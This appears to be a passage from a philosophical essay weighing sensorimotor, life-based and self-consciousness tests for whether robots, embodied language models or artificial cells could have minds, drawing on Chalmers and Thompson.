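A factory arm that repeats a fixed motion without sensors has a body but no sensorimotor skill. A robot that has learned to find its way around a building, and adjusts when a wheel slips, has a much better claim to such skill. It is also located among the things its sensors detect. But this does not make it aware of its location, and a transcendental argument that starts from self-consciousness does not apply to a robot that has no thoughts about itself.

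A robot that passes the sensorimotor test can still fail the life-based one, because it does not produce or maintain itself. Suppose engineers connect a language model to such a robot and train the two together. According to Chalmers, recent work suggests that models trained on text need surprisingly little further training for this. A sensorimotor theorist would have some reason to say that the system had begun to perceive its surroundings. An enactivist like Thompson would have no reason to think it was any closer to having a mind, because arms and cameras would not make its existence depend on its own activity.

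By contrast, the self-producing machine could meet the life-based requirement with almost no sensorimotor skill. An artificial cell that never moved would meet it if the cell repaired its membrane and adjusted its chemistry when fuel ran short. There would be little reason to credit such a cell with a point of view on the objects around it. If it could also swim towards its fuel, it would have some basic sensorimotor skill, though far less than the robot.

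Only something like an artificial animal would pass all three tests, and nobody has built one. An existing system that fails them might still think, if the arguments behind the tests are unsound or apply only to perception or consciousness. It might also fail to think for reasons unrelated to bodies. Chalmers mentions several such arguments, including that language models have no intention to communicate and that they merely recombine patterns in their training text. Giving a language model a robot body would not answer either argument.
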